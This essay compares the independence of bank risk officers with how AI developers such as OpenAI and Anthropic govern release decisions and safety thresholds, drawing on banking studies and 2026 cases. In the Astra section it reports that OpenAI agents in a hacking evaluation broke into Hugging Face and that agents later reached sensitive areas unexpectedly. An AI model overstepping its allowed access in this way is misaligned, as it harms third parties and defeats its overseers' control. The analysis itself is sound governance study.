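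A loan with a 95 percent chance of earning $10 million and a 5 percent chance of losing $50 million earns $7 million on average, so a large bank should usually make it. But a risk officer who gets blamed for losses and never for missed profits has good reason to refuse. The executive who overrules her may be correcting for that bias, and if the loan then fails, the failure alone does not show he was wrong. Stulz (2022), in *Risk Management Failures*, similarly separates poor assessments by risk managers from decisions that were reasonable at the time but lost money. Kaplan and Mikes, in *Risk Management*, argue that good risk management adds value partly by letting a firm take on riskier projects.

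The argument is also a reason to doubt the usual preference for keeping risk officers at a distance from the business. A distant officer may be harder to capture than one who works closely with the business, but may learn about a deal too late to change its terms. At Credit Suisse, the business's own risk team heard things from Archegos that the independent team did not. The model partly supports this view, because in it a business is more willing to share information with a superior whose choices are likely to suit it.

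MF Global is the best case for this view, because the directors heard Roseman's warning before they decided. Calling the risk function powerless there comes close to saying that a board must always obey its risk officer. Lehman's executives can similarly defend their decision to raise the firm-wide limit at the end of 2006, when Antoncic also favored an increase but disagreed with them about its size.

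The defense is weaker where no one with authority made an informed choice. Washington Mutual's directors could not weigh Cathcart's latest estimates if managers kept him off the agenda. At Credit Suisse, the business proposed gentler terms and risk staff mostly agreed, so for long periods there was no objection for an executive to overrule. At Lehman, executives never told the board that they had stopped applying the single transaction limit. A right to overrule advisers does not include a right to withhold their advice from the people who are supposed to decide. The size of the possible loss also matters. A gamble's average value is a poor guide if the loss would exceed the bank's capital, because a failed bank cannot make up the money on later loans.

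A risk function can also have real power without approving every deal. Aghion and Tirole contrast their model, in which no one knows at first which project is best, with cases where everyone knows in advance what counts as misconduct. Closer checking can discourage initiative when people are searching for good projects, but it makes them behave better when the rule is already clear. A risk limit is much closer to a clear rule. The risk staff can insist that the business stay below the limit until the board openly raises it, and let the business choose its own deals within it.

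## Evidence from larger samples of banks

Investigators rarely search the files of sound banks, so the six cases cannot show how many other banks came to no harm after raising their limits or replacing a risk officer who had been critical.

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 banks fail, and investigators discover that 80 percent of the failed banks had replaced their CRO in the previous two years. The value of CRO turnover as a warning sign depends on how many of the 950 surviving banks had also replaced their CRO.

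| | If 70% of survivors replaced their CRO | If 20% of survivors replaced their CRO |
|---|---|---|
| Failed banks that replaced the CRO | 40 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
| Surviving banks that replaced the CRO | 665 of 950 | 190 of 950 |
| Failure rate among banks that replaced the CRO | 5.7% (40 of 705) | 17.4% (40 of 230) |
| Failure rate among banks that kept the CRO | 3.4% (10 of 295) | 1.3% (10 of 770) |

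In both columns of the table, 5 percent of all the banks fail. If 70 percent of survivors replaced their CRO, learning that a bank replaced its CRO raises its estimated chance of failure from 5 percent to 5.7 percent. If 20 percent of survivors did, the estimate more than triples. Case studies of failed banks supply only the first row, which is the same in both columns, so they can't show which column is closer to the truth.

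Studies of many banks can fill in the other rows, but they lose most of the detail. Researchers cannot read the e-mails of several hundred banks, so they work from what banks publish, such as job titles, executives' pay and the number of committee meetings.

### An index of rank and pay

In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2012) tried to measure how much weight a bank gave its risk function. They studied 72 listed American bank holding companies, which held 78 percent of the banking system's assets at the end of 2007. For each year from 1994 to 2009, they collected six facts about each company, mostly from its filings with the SEC.

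| Component of the index | How they measured it | Average across all banks and years |
|---|---|---|
| CRO present | An officer manages risk across the whole company | 80.6% had one |
| Executive rank | The CRO is an executive officer | 40.2% |
| High pay | The CRO is among the five best-paid executives | 20.5% |
| Relative pay | The CRO's pay without shares and options, divided by the chief executive's total pay | 31.3% |
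| Experienced risk committee | At least one independent director on the board's risk committee has worked in banking or finance | 30.7% |
| Active risk committee | The committee meets more often than the average one | 43.9% |

They combined the six components into one number with principal component analysis, which gives the most weight to those that tend to rise and fall together, so they did not have to decide which component mattered most.

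The index measures effective independence better than an organization chart does, because a bank has to give something up to grant rank and pay. If two banks have identical charts, but one pays its CRO 40 percent as much as its chief executive and the other pays 10 percent, the first CRO probably has more standing in an argument with the head of trading. Whether a bank had a CRO at all was much less informative. Only 40 percent of the banks had one in 1994, but all did by 2008, so having a CRO could not distinguish the banks that came through that year well from those that did not. Even in 2009, the CRO was among the five best-paid executives at only 43.5 percent of the banks.

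Even so, the index does not directly measure whether a CRO hears of decisions in time, objects to them, changes them or keeps the job afterwards, so a well-paid CRO who agrees to everything scores as high as one who argues. The pay data are also thin, because companies have to disclose pay only for their five best-paid executives. In about four-fifths of cases, Ellul and Yerramilli had no figure for a CRO. They usually assumed a figure just below the fifth executive's pay, or used the finance chief's pay if the bank had no CRO. They argue that this overrates banks with weak CROs, which makes any benefit from strong ones harder to detect.

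### What the index predicted

Their main measure was tail risk, the average loss on a bank's shares over the worst 5 percent of trading days in a year, or 12 or 13 days. Tail risk averaged 4.7 percent. They compared banks whose scores on the index differed by one standard deviation, roughly the gap between a middling bank and one in the top sixth.

| Comparison | Tail risk at the higher score |
|---|---|
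| Different banks in 2007 and 2008, by their scores in 2005 and 2006 | 10.6% lower |
| Different banks, 1995 to 2010 | 5.4% lower |
| The same bank at different times, 1995 to 2010 | 13.2% lower |

These percentages are shares of the average loss, so even the largest would reduce a loss of 4.7 percent on a bad day to about 4.1 percent. That reduction is worthwhile but would not rescue a bank in serious trouble. Banks with stronger risk functions before the crisis also had fewer bad loans and higher profits during it. Ellul and Yerramilli urge great caution about the size of the crisis effects, because a simple comparison of banks can miss important differences between them. The higher share returns appeared only in the crisis years, so investors may have ignored risk controls until the crisis frightened them.

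It is less clear what the stronger risk functions prevented. Banks with higher scores seemed to hold fewer mortgage securities without a government-backed guarantee, but the link was statistically insignificant once the researchers accounted for the disproportionately large holdings of the very biggest banks. They also found no link between a bank's score before the crisis and the amount of derivatives it held for trading.

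Separating the CRO's relative pay from the quality of the board's risk committee shows that the CRO was only part of the explanation. During the crisis, lower tail risk and fewer bad loans were associated mainly with a better committee, while higher profits were associated mainly with a better-paid CRO. In comparisons of the same bank over time, neither measure alone was significantly associated with tail risk. The study is therefore poor evidence that a bank can make itself safer just by paying its CRO more. It fits better with the experience of Cathcart and Roseman, who needed directors willing to act on what they were told.

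Ellul and Yerramilli also added ten investment firms to the sample, including Lehman, MF Global and Credit Suisse, and the main results held. They cite a 2009 study of mortgage lenders that similarly found lower default rates on loans from lenders whose risk managers received a larger share of the top five executives' pay.

### Reporting to the board

Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, examined a reporting line that Moore had wanted at HBOS. They measured how well a sample of up to 372 American banks performed in 2007 and 2008.

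Aebi and colleagues found that banks whose CRO reported directly to the board had significantly better share returns and return on equity than banks whose CRO reported to the chief executive or someone else in the company. Most banks' shares were falling, so a better return often meant a smaller loss. The study controlled for board size, board independence and the chief executive's shareholding. These standard governance measures mostly had no significant link with performance, and some were associated with worse results.

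A direct reporting line is a mark of formal independence, so this is some evidence that formal protections have value. But the study measured how shareholders fared, which is not quite the same as how much risk the bank took. A board that asks to hear from its CRO directly may also pay more attention to risk in general, and that attention, rather than the reporting line, could explain the result.

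### Firms that acted on early warnings

Supervisors could ask firms about matters that public filings do not cover. The Senior Supervisors Group's *Observations on Risk Management Practices during the Recent Market Turbulence* (2008) compared 11 large banks and securities firms, some of which had done well and others badly up to the end of 2007. The group, made up of seven agencies from five countries, sent the firms a long questionnaire and met their senior managers in November 2007.

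They did not find that independence separated the better firms from the worse ones. Independence "was not cited as an issue" at any of the firms they visited. At firms that avoided large losses, the risk function had authority as well as independence, and its staff dealt directly and often with senior business managers. At firms in greater difficulty, risk staff had less contact with the business. This supports the argument that a risk officer can be too far from the business to be useful.

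The supervisors described some unnamed firms where warnings changed what the firm owned. In the summer of 2006, managers at these firms took their concerns about emerging risks to the chief executive, the CRO and other senior people. That gave the firms up to a year to sell or hedge their riskiest assets while it was still cheap. Senior managers made a plan for the whole firm rather than leaving each business to decide for itself. Some of these firms had noticed changing default rates in their consumer lending businesses and used that information to adjust how many mortgage-related securities they held for repackaging. Several others cut back on leveraged loans as the terms got worse for lenders, a step Lehman took too late.

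By the first half of 2007, senior managers at virtually every firm were discussing the changes in the market, but exiting positions was already becoming too difficult for the slower firms. The Senior Supervisors Group also found that some firms had recognized the additional risks and accepted them, so a timely warning did not always lead a firm to sell.

This evidence helps explain how warnings are passed on within firms, but it is a weak test. When the supervisors judged firms' practices, they already knew which firms had lost money, and managers at successful firms will naturally give flattering accounts of how decisions were made. The Senior Supervisors Group acknowledged that its conclusions rested mainly on supervisors' judgments and that it had finished its analysis before the turmoil ended. Firms that looked well managed in its report, which came out in March 2008, had yet to go through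 the worst of the crisis.

### Whether caution comes first

All these comparisons are vulnerable to confounding, in which a hidden common cause explains both the CRO's standing and the bank's safety. A cautious bank may give its CRO high rank and generous pay, and also refuse dangerous loans. Its CRO's pay would then predict safety even if the CRO had no effect on lending.

Reverse causation is a different problem, in which the risk a bank takes determines how strong its risk function is. A bank that plans to take large risks has good reason to hire a strong CRO. If many banks did this, strong risk functions would appear at risky banks and look useless even if they worked. Ellul and Yerramilli found signs of this pattern. Scores were higher at banks with less capital, banks that traded more derivatives, and banks whose chief executives earned more when the share price was volatile.

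They used the Russian financial crisis of 1998 to test which explanation was more important. If banks adjusted their controls to their risks, those with the largest losses in 1998 should have strengthened their risk functions most. Instead, those banks had lower scores than others over the next decade, and their scores improved no faster. This suggests that some banks consistently preferred more risk and cared little about controlling it, a common cause that could produce a misleading result.

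Comparing each bank with itself over time removes the effect of anything permanent about the bank, including a lasting culture. The link between the index and tail risk remained in this comparison, but other changes at the bank could still explain it. A new chief executive might cut lending and promote the CRO in the same year, and the combined effect on risk would then look like the effect of the promotion alone.

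To separate the effect of risk controls from a bank's own appetite for risk, Ellul and Yerramilli used the fact that most banks strengthened their controls between 1998 and 2000. For each bank, they calculated the average improvement among other banks of similar size and used it to predict the bank's own score from 2001 onwards. Competitors do not reorganize their risk departments because of one bank's appetite for risk, so the predicted score should not reflect that appetite. Banks with higher predicted scores also had lower tail risk.

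The method works only if reforms at similar banks affect a bank's risk solely through its own risk function. That is doubtful, because banks of similar size tend to face the same rules and enter the same businesses. The researchers attributed part of the improvement to a 1999 law that removed some old restrictions on banks, and that law could also have changed banks' risks directly. They concluded that shifting preferences could not explain the whole link, though they thought both explanations were important in practice and very hard to separate.

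The chief executive's character is one possible common cause. Bushman, Davidson and colleagues (2017) studied how risk management and tail risk varied with chief executives' materialism, and found that the proportion of banks run by materialistic chief executives rose significantly between 1994 and 2004. In some of their tests, Ellul and Yerramilli controlled for whether a bank had recently changed its chief executive, but not for the new one's character.

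Aebi and colleagues' adjustments for ordinary governance help less with this problem, because two boards can look the same on paper even if one is much more cautious. The supervisors who compared 11 firms did not try to solve it.

### When the law required a CRO

A law that forces reluctant banks to appoint a CRO offers a better test, because preferences no longer determine which banks have one. In 2010 the Dodd-Frank Act, the main American banking reform after the crisis, required listed banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a board risk committee, and those with at least $50 billion to have a CRO as well. Banks had until 2015 to comply.

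Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues (2019), in *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk*, followed 94 banks from 2005 to 2015. They first compared large banks that had to create a post or committee with large banks that already had one when the law passed. Suppose that after the change, daily swings in share prices shrink from 3 percent to 2 percent in the first group and from 2.8 percent to 1.8 percent in the second. Because both groups' swings fell by one point, the drop in the first group can't be credited to the new CROs.

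The researchers found strong evidence that bank risk fell after the law passed, but they detected no separate effect from the required risk committees. They found weak evidence that the required chief risk officers (CROs) increased risk. They then compared banks just above each size threshold with similar banks just below it that did not have to comply. For the CRO requirement, they used banks with $20 billion to $80 billion in assets. They found no effect from either the committees or the CROs.

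One explanation is that banks treated the rules as a nuisance and complied on paper. The average bank used the word "risk" 170 times in its annual report for 2005 and 322 times in the one for 2015, which shows how easily the language of risk management can spread. Balasubramanyan and colleagues also cite a 2015 study by Hines and Peters, who concluded that the risk committees financial firms set up voluntarily between 1994 and 2008 had a largely symbolic effect. Bank Director's *Do Risk Committees and Chief Risk Officers Make Banks Safer?* pointed out that JPMorgan Chase had both a risk committee and a CRO when it lost $6 billion on a failed trading strategy in 2012. That case has the same flaw as the six failures, because it became famous for the loss.

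The study left out banks that failed or were acquired, so it cannot show whether a CRO helps a bank avoid failure. The data end in 2015, so they contain little or no information about how banks that waited until the deadline fared afterwards. The researchers could record whether a bank had an executive with "risk" in the title, but not whether that person was competent or reported to the right people.

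The results are compatible with those of Ellul and Yerramilli, who measured the CRO's rank and pay as well as whether a bank had one. A bank that appoints a CRO only because the law requires it may give the new officer little money or standing. The experiment is better evidence that such an appointment achieves little than that a powerful CRO would achieve little.

### How a CRO can encourage risk

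CROs may even make banks take more risk. Kim Pernell, Jiwook Jung and Frank Dobbin argued this in *The Hazards of Expert Control*, after studying derivatives at the 157 largest American banks between 1995 and 2010. A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as a share price, an interest rate or whether a borrower defaults.

Banks with a chief risk officer (CRO) made substantially more use of the riskiest kinds of derivatives, according to the University of Toronto. These were credit derivatives, swaps and options that banks arranged privately with each other rather than trading on an exchange. Such contracts can be hard to sell, and the other party may fail to pay. Banks with a CRO did not make more use of futures and forwards, which are older and simpler.

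The researchers' first explanation is that CROs saw their job as maximizing risk-adjusted returns, meaning profit per unit of measured risk, rather than reducing risk. Risk managers had gained influence during the banking troubles of the 1980s and lost it in the calmer 1990s, so they presented themselves as people who could raise profits. After a series of scandals, new rules in the early 2000s encouraged banks to promote them to senior positions. They considered an unused margin of safety wasteful. Pernell told the American Sociological Association that they regarded derivatives as tools for taking risk up to "the edge of allowable limits."

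Suppose a derivative earns $10 million in 98 years out of 100 and loses $600 million in each of the other two. On average it loses $2.2 million a year. But a one-year VaR at 95 percent confidence excludes losses that occur less often than one year in 20, so the measured risk is close to zero and the risk-adjusted return looks excellent. A CRO who trusted this measure would recommend buying more, and a CRO with more influence would lead the bank to buy more of these contracts.

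The researchers call the second explanation "organizational licensing." Psychologists use the term moral licensing for people's tendency to behave worse after doing something that makes them feel virtuous. After a bank appoints a CRO, trading desk managers can come to believe that someone else is looking after risk, so they police their own trades less.

This could happen even with a competent CRO who wants to reduce risk. Suppose traders propose 20 bad trades a year and their manager used to block 15 of them. After the CRO is appointed, the manager stops checking and the CRO catches 12. The CRO has a respectable record, but the bank now makes eight bad trades a year instead of five.

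The two explanations have different remedies. If CROs are chasing returns, giving them more power makes matters worse, and the bank needs to change what it asks of them. If managers have become careless, the bank can hold them accountable for their own losses again without weakening the CRO. *The Rise of Risky Derivatives* (Dobbin 2016), an earlier version of the argument, emphasized that risk experts wanted to secure their place in managing for shareholder value. It also gave a larger role to chief executives and fund managers, who may have wanted the derivatives anyway.

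Reverse causation is a serious objection too. A bank about to expand its derivatives business has an obvious reason to hire a CRO first, and its derivatives would then increase whatever the new officer did. JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America and Wells Fargo all increased their use sharply after appointing CROs, but that is consistent with either explanation. The result for futures and forwards weakens the objection somewhat, because a bank that was trading more of everything would probably have bought more of those as well. It does not rule out that a bank planned to enter only the new markets. If banks appointed CROs to show compliance with new laws, as Pernell argues, such plans are a less likely explanation, though the appointments were still the banks' own choice.

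Pernell and colleagues also measured banks' use of derivatives, while Ellul and Yerramilli measured losses on banks' worst days. A bank can use a swap to reduce a risk it already has, so holding more derivatives does not always make it riskier. Pernell and colleagues compared banks with and without a CRO, while Ellul and Yerramilli also scored the CRO's rank and pay and the board's oversight. CROs may have encouraged derivatives on average even if banks with stronger oversight had smaller losses on their worst days. Balasubramanyan and colleagues found weak evidence that CROs required by the Dodd-Frank Act increased risk. This fits the licensing explanation, but it comes from only one of their two methods.

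CROs also differed in how they understood their job. *Risk Management at Crunch Time* describes some risk functions that aimed to influence major decisions and others that aimed to build risk measures into how the bank judged performance. Studies that record only whether a bank has a CRO do not capture this difference.

Pernell acknowledged that Canada is a difficult case for her theory. Many Canadian banks also appointed CROs before the crisis but had much less trouble with derivatives. She suggested that Canadian CROs may have had different professional aims, or that chief executives and large investors may have controlled them better. If their aims did differ, a CRO's title and salary are a poor guide to a bank's safety unless one also knows what the bank hired the CRO to do.

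## Release decisions and safety thresholds at AI developers

Data on large samples of banks can show who held which title and what the job paid, but seldom whose view prevailed in a disagreement. For AI developers, the evidence comes from a few large companies that have published rules on how they will handle a dangerous model. Some of their decisions are public in enough detail to compare with those rules. Safety teams at these companies mostly advise executives who have reasons to release the model, and outsiders can rarely find out what the teams advised.

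### Who can stop a model at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes safety thresholds for three abilities: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, attacking computer systems, and speeding up AI research. In biology, a model reaches the lower threshold, High, if it can meaningfully help a novice create a known threat. It reaches the upper threshold, Critical, if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can carry out the whole process with laboratory equipment and without human help.

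Under its own rules, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a model rated High. For a model rated Critical, it also needs safeguards during development, and it must "halt further development" until it has specified what those safeguards should be.

The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, reviews the test results and judges whether a model has crossed a threshold. It can recommend release, more testing or stronger safeguards. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and can do so without the group. The same person appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms. OpenAI also wants the group to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible." The group resembles Lehman's CRO, who could argue about the firm's limit but not enforce it.

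The board can reverse a chief executive's decision. OpenAI has stated that the board's Safety and Security Committee, together with the full board, can delay a release until the company deals with its safety concerns. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, described a weaker power in an interview published by Fortune (2025), saying that the committee could "request delays of model releases" until certain safeguards were in place. He declined to say whether it had ever halted or altered a release, because its proceedings are confidential. Outsiders therefore cannot tell a committee that has never needed to intervene from one that has been unwilling to.

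The chief executive also decides whether to change the thresholds, as with releases, after the Safety Advisory Group reviews each proposed change and makes a recommendation. In May 2026 OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal duties in California and the European Union. The legal department oversees changes to this framework. Important changes go to the board committee "for oversight," which is not quite the same as approval, and OpenAI must publish them with its reasons within 30 days.

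OpenAI's newer document has more legal force but a weaker rule. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own published framework, whereas Lehman's limits did not legally bind its executives. Both OpenAI documents define the highest level of hacking ability in almost the same words, but only the *Preparedness Framework* requires OpenAI to halt development at that level. OpenAI describes that framework as its own approach, which in places goes beyond legal requirements.

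In September 2026 OpenAI proposed a stronger check on reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. Its guidelines, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, would require structured safety documents before any such run continues on a frontier model. According to a Chinese news report, 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, someone from another team would look for flaws in the safety argument and write a dissenting report, which the training team would have to answer. The head of research or a vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist would then review the argument, and any of them could veto the run.

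The *Preparedness Framework* gives the head of safety no such power. The dissenting report could also help, since it makes objecting part of the procedure and the objector doesn't have to volunteer. But OpenAI was still implementing the guidelines when it published them, and the veto applies only to training, so the chief executive still decides on releases.

### Anthropic and the other developers

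From October 2024 until February 2026, under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and an official called the Responsible Scaling Officer decided together whether a model's safeguards were adequate. The board had to approve any change to the policy in advance, including a looser threshold, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outsiders with no financial stake in the company. At OpenAI, the board can undo such a change but does not have to approve it in advance.

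Anthropic has since rebuilt the policy around regular reports on the risks of its models. The latest version described here, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on July 8, 2026, and includes outside review of those reports. In April 2026, Anthropic had given the Trust the power to request a review and to approve the company's choice of reviewers. The power to approve reviewers is valuable because a company could otherwise choose one with ties to it, as HBOS did when it had its own auditor investigate Moore's complaint. Both powers only help the Trust learn of a danger, and a trustee who learned of one would still need someone else to act on it.

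Three other developers published rules in 2025 that were less precise about who decides. Google DeepMind left plans for handling a dangerous model to internal councils, including one for the safety of very advanced AI. Meta promised to stop developing a model that posed a critical risk, but left the judgment to senior decision-makers. Elon Musk's xAI planned to give each major risk an owner responsible for reducing it. An outsider could not predict from these arrangements alone who would win if the safety staff wanted to stop a model and the chief executive did not.

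### Two early releases

In 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 on users of its Bing search engine in India. The two companies had a joint safety board that was supposed to review such releases. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New York Times in June 2024 he had heard that Microsoft went ahead without the board's approval. Microsoft at first denied that the tests had used any OpenAI model. It then acknowledged that some had included results from an early version of GPT-4, and that the board had not reviewed the tests beforehand, though it approved them later.

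The board could not have objected in time to a test it had not reviewed, so this is a fairly clear failure of the first condition for effective independence. Its later approval may mean the test was harmless. However, real users had by then already tried what the board was being asked to endorse, so refusing would have been more awkward than refusing before the test.

OpenAI's safety staff had little time to examine GPT-4o before its release in May 2024. The Washington Post reported that July that OpenAI had squeezed the safety tests into about a week to meet its launch date, and had planned a launch party before anyone knew the results. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. A member of the testing team said that the staff had completed the tests, but that this was not the best way to do them.

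A week may have been enough, since models in 2024 were much less capable than those of 2026. No one reported that longer tests would have uncovered a danger, or that the staff had asked OpenAI to postpone the launch. The main problem was that OpenAI set the launch date before it had the safety staff's results, when it should have waited for them. A bad result would have forced the staff to ask the company to cancel its plans. A short deadline makes a right to object less useful, as it does for the credit officer who gets her data late.

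### OpenAI's decision on Astra

Events in the summer of 2026 tested the rules more severely. In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a hacking evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Weeks later, OpenAI found signs that Astra, a new model not involved in the break-in, might have reached the Critical threshold for hacking.

| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's action |
|---|---|
| After the July break-in | Paused some training, including part of Astra's, for two weeks |
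| August 7 | Announced that it could not rule out a Critical hacking ability in Astra |
| August 18 | Kept its largest planned training run on hold and announced changes to the *Preparedness Framework* |
| August 28 | Restarted the large run under new safety and security requirements |
| September 1 | Declared Astra Critical, and its safeguards good enough for release |
| September 3 | Released it as GPT-6 Astra |

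Much of this reflects well on OpenAI. Astra scored 100 percent on a test of turning known security flaws into working attacks. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), staff worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so they built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, and used two previously unknown flaws. The threshold refers to "many" well-protected systems, which is vague enough that a company could argue its model falls short. OpenAI did not, even though the designation obliged it to add safeguards and limit access.

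OpenAI also slowed its own research. When it first announced its concerns about Astra, it paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Eleven days later, it acknowledged "great cost and delays to frontier research" in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

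It is less clear whether OpenAI followed its own rule. In April 2025, it wrote that it expected to update the *Preparedness Framework* before any of its models reached Critical. That text sets out detailed security practices for High models but none for Critical ones, and requires OpenAI to halt development until it has specified practices for Critical models. When OpenAI announced the rewrite on August 18, most of the framework still dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Two weeks later, OpenAI judged Astra under the existing version.

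On a strict reading of the rule, OpenAI should have stopped all development of Astra on August 7. The *Frontier Governance Framework* describes OpenAI's practice of treating a model as over a threshold when the company cannot rule that out. Some of Astra's training continued while OpenAI was still defining and introducing its new security requirements. OpenAI could answer that the rule applies only once a model has actually reached Critical. It did not announce that Astra had done so until September 1, and by then it had stricter safeguards in place. Both readings are defensible because the rule does not establish how much OpenAI has to specify or who checks that it has done so.

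The decision to release the model involved a similar judgment. In tests designed to trick Astra into helping with attacks, it refused 91.5 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent for the previous model. OpenAI relied on other safeguards to catch the roughly one request in 12 that Astra still went along with. There is no fixed limit on how many such failures are acceptable. Under the framework, the chief executive decides which remaining risks to accept.

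The safety function clearly heard about Astra in time, since the company's safety tests started the process. OpenAI delayed the model and strengthened its safeguards, so the outcome changed as well. But neither of OpenAI's main posts about these decisions mentions the Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI reports what "we" concluded, so readers cannot tell whether the group asked for the delays, accepted them, or wanted longer ones.

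On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, alleging that it was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. OpenAI had said in September that it believed the safeguards on its released models would have prevented the incident. That is only a partial defense, since the agents were running in an internal evaluation without those safeguards. Because the allegation concerns the safeguards themselves, California could prove it and the court still may not learn whether anyone in the safety function had objected to them. Internal messages disclosed in the case could reveal more about that than the verdict.

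OpenAI has paused at least once more since Astra's release. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) reported on September 29 that the company had stopped training its latest model after more reports of agents reaching sensitive areas and behaving unexpectedly.

### Caution from the top at Anthropic

In April 2026, Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organizations because the model's hacking ability had increased sharply. Those organizations could use it to find and fix flaws in their software. In June, Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

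In November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a further delay. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had put off pretraining its next model, the first stage of training, by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse, although smaller-scale research continued.

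These decisions are good evidence that a developer can hold back while its competitors carry on. At Lehman, a shortage of cash stopped the new lending, but Anthropic acted without such an outside shock. With Mythos Preview, it gave up sales of a model it had already built.

They are much weaker evidence that Anthropic's safety function is independent. Amodei announced the November delay himself, and a cautious chief executive might have ordered it even if the safety staff had no power. Independence matters most when the safety staff want to stop and the chief executive wants to continue, and neither announcement shows what Anthropic would do then. A company that relies on its chief executive's caution could lose that protection when the chief executive is replaced or comes under more pressure from investors.

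The same reasoning applies to decisions to go ahead with a release. OpenAI's release of Astra would not show that its safety staff were powerless if they had examined the safeguards and agreed they were good enough.

### When a company moves its own threshold

Developers wrote their first thresholds for models that did not yet exist, so they were bound to make some revisions. As with a bank's limit, a change alone is weak evidence of bad faith. Lehman's limit increases suggest checking whether an AI developer's model was already near the threshold, who changed the threshold, what reason they published, and whether the safety function agreed.

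The timing of a change to a safety test matters even when the reason for the change is good. Suppose a developer has promised not to release any model that solves more than half of 40 hacking tasks, then discovers that ten of the tasks have solutions online and removes them.

| | Tasks solved before the change | Tasks solved after the change | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best model is weak | 8 of 40 (20%) | 6 of 30 (20%) | None |
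| A new model is strong | 24 of 40 (60%) | 14 of 30 (47%) | The company can release it |

The correction is equally sensible in both rows, but in the second the company has a strong reason to look for flaws in the test, and might not have looked if the model had scored 45 percent. Bad timing is a reason to examine a revision more closely rather than to reject it, because often no one can know what is wrong with a threshold until a model gets close to it. The safety function's opinion is especially useful here, since its members can usually judge whether the correction is genuine and should have less to gain from the release.

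OpenAI revised its safety framework in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously said it would not release a model that presented more than a "medium" risk. The new version removed the medium level and allowed OpenAI to release models rated High if they had sufficient safeguards. It also dropped persuasion from the dangers it tracks.

OpenAI said that the "low" and "medium" levels had played no practical part in its work. It also said that persuasion did not meet its new criteria, which include a plausible route to thousands of deaths or serious injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and that it would address persuasion through other policies. The old limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards, so the new rule loosened it less than it may seem. But OpenAI replaced a stated maximum with a judgment about whether the safeguards are sufficient,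 which leaves more to the chief executive's discretion.

The revision also let OpenAI adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm what the rival has done and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. Fortune described the clause more broadly, as permission to consider releasing a model with a critical risk if a competitor had already released a similar one. AI safety and security experts disagreed about the revision, and some praised OpenAI for publishing it voluntarily.

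Anthropic made a more basic change to its safety policy on February 24, 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the original policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level of danger. The new version replaced that pledge with more flexible responses. A board member wrote of no longer "tying [ourselves] to the mast," according to Semafor, and an executive said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead."

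| Question | OpenAI, April 2025 | Anthropic, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Was a model near the threshold? | Probably; OpenAI expected models to create a meaningful risk of severe harm soon | Probably; Anthropic had written that month that the next thresholds were getting harder to rule out |
| Who had the power to make the change? | The chief executive, after a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group | The board, after consulting the Trust |
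| What reason did the company publish? | The old levels had no practical use, and persuasion did not fit the criteria | One company gains little by pausing alone |
| Did the safety function agree? | The framework's change log does not record the group's recommendation | Apparently, but the executive who defended the change also had an interest in the company's growth |

That executive was Jared Kaplan, a founder and the chief science officer, whom Anthropic had made its Responsible Scaling Officer in October 2024. His support suggests that no one forced the change on the official responsible for the policy. But a founder who also leads research is not very independent of the business. HBOS's sales executives had a similar conflict when they ran Group Risk, though Kaplan knew far more about the dangers he was judging.

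Anthropic's reason was that its competitors would not stop. Lehman dropped its cap on single loans partly for a similar reason. The argument is weak for a bank, because a bank that turns down a bad loan avoids the loss even if a competitor makes it. It is stronger for an AI developer, which does not escape a danger to the whole public by stopping alone. If another company soon builds an equally dangerous model with weaker safeguards, the pause may do little good, and the more careful company may lose its influence over how others behave.

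That makes the argument stronger for Anthropic than it was for Lehman, but also harder to limit. Every developer can cite the others as a reason not to pause, and if all of them do, none will. OpenAI's clause about rivals at least requires a public announcement and evidence about a particular model. Anthropic's new policy has an appendix of commitments related to competitors, and it added risk reports and outside review, so the company gave something in exchange for the pledge. Those additions make it easier for others to learn about a danger, but they do not replace a promise to stop.

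On this test, neither revision is as bad as Lehman's. Both companies announced their changes and gave reasons that a reasonable person could accept, while Lehman's directors were told nothing about the cap on single loans. OpenAI gave better reasons, mostly about whether the thresholds measured the right things, while Anthropic followed a better procedure, because its chief executive could not make the change alone. Both acted late enough to raise suspicion, and neither provided a statement from safety staff with no stake in the release, which would best answer that suspicion.

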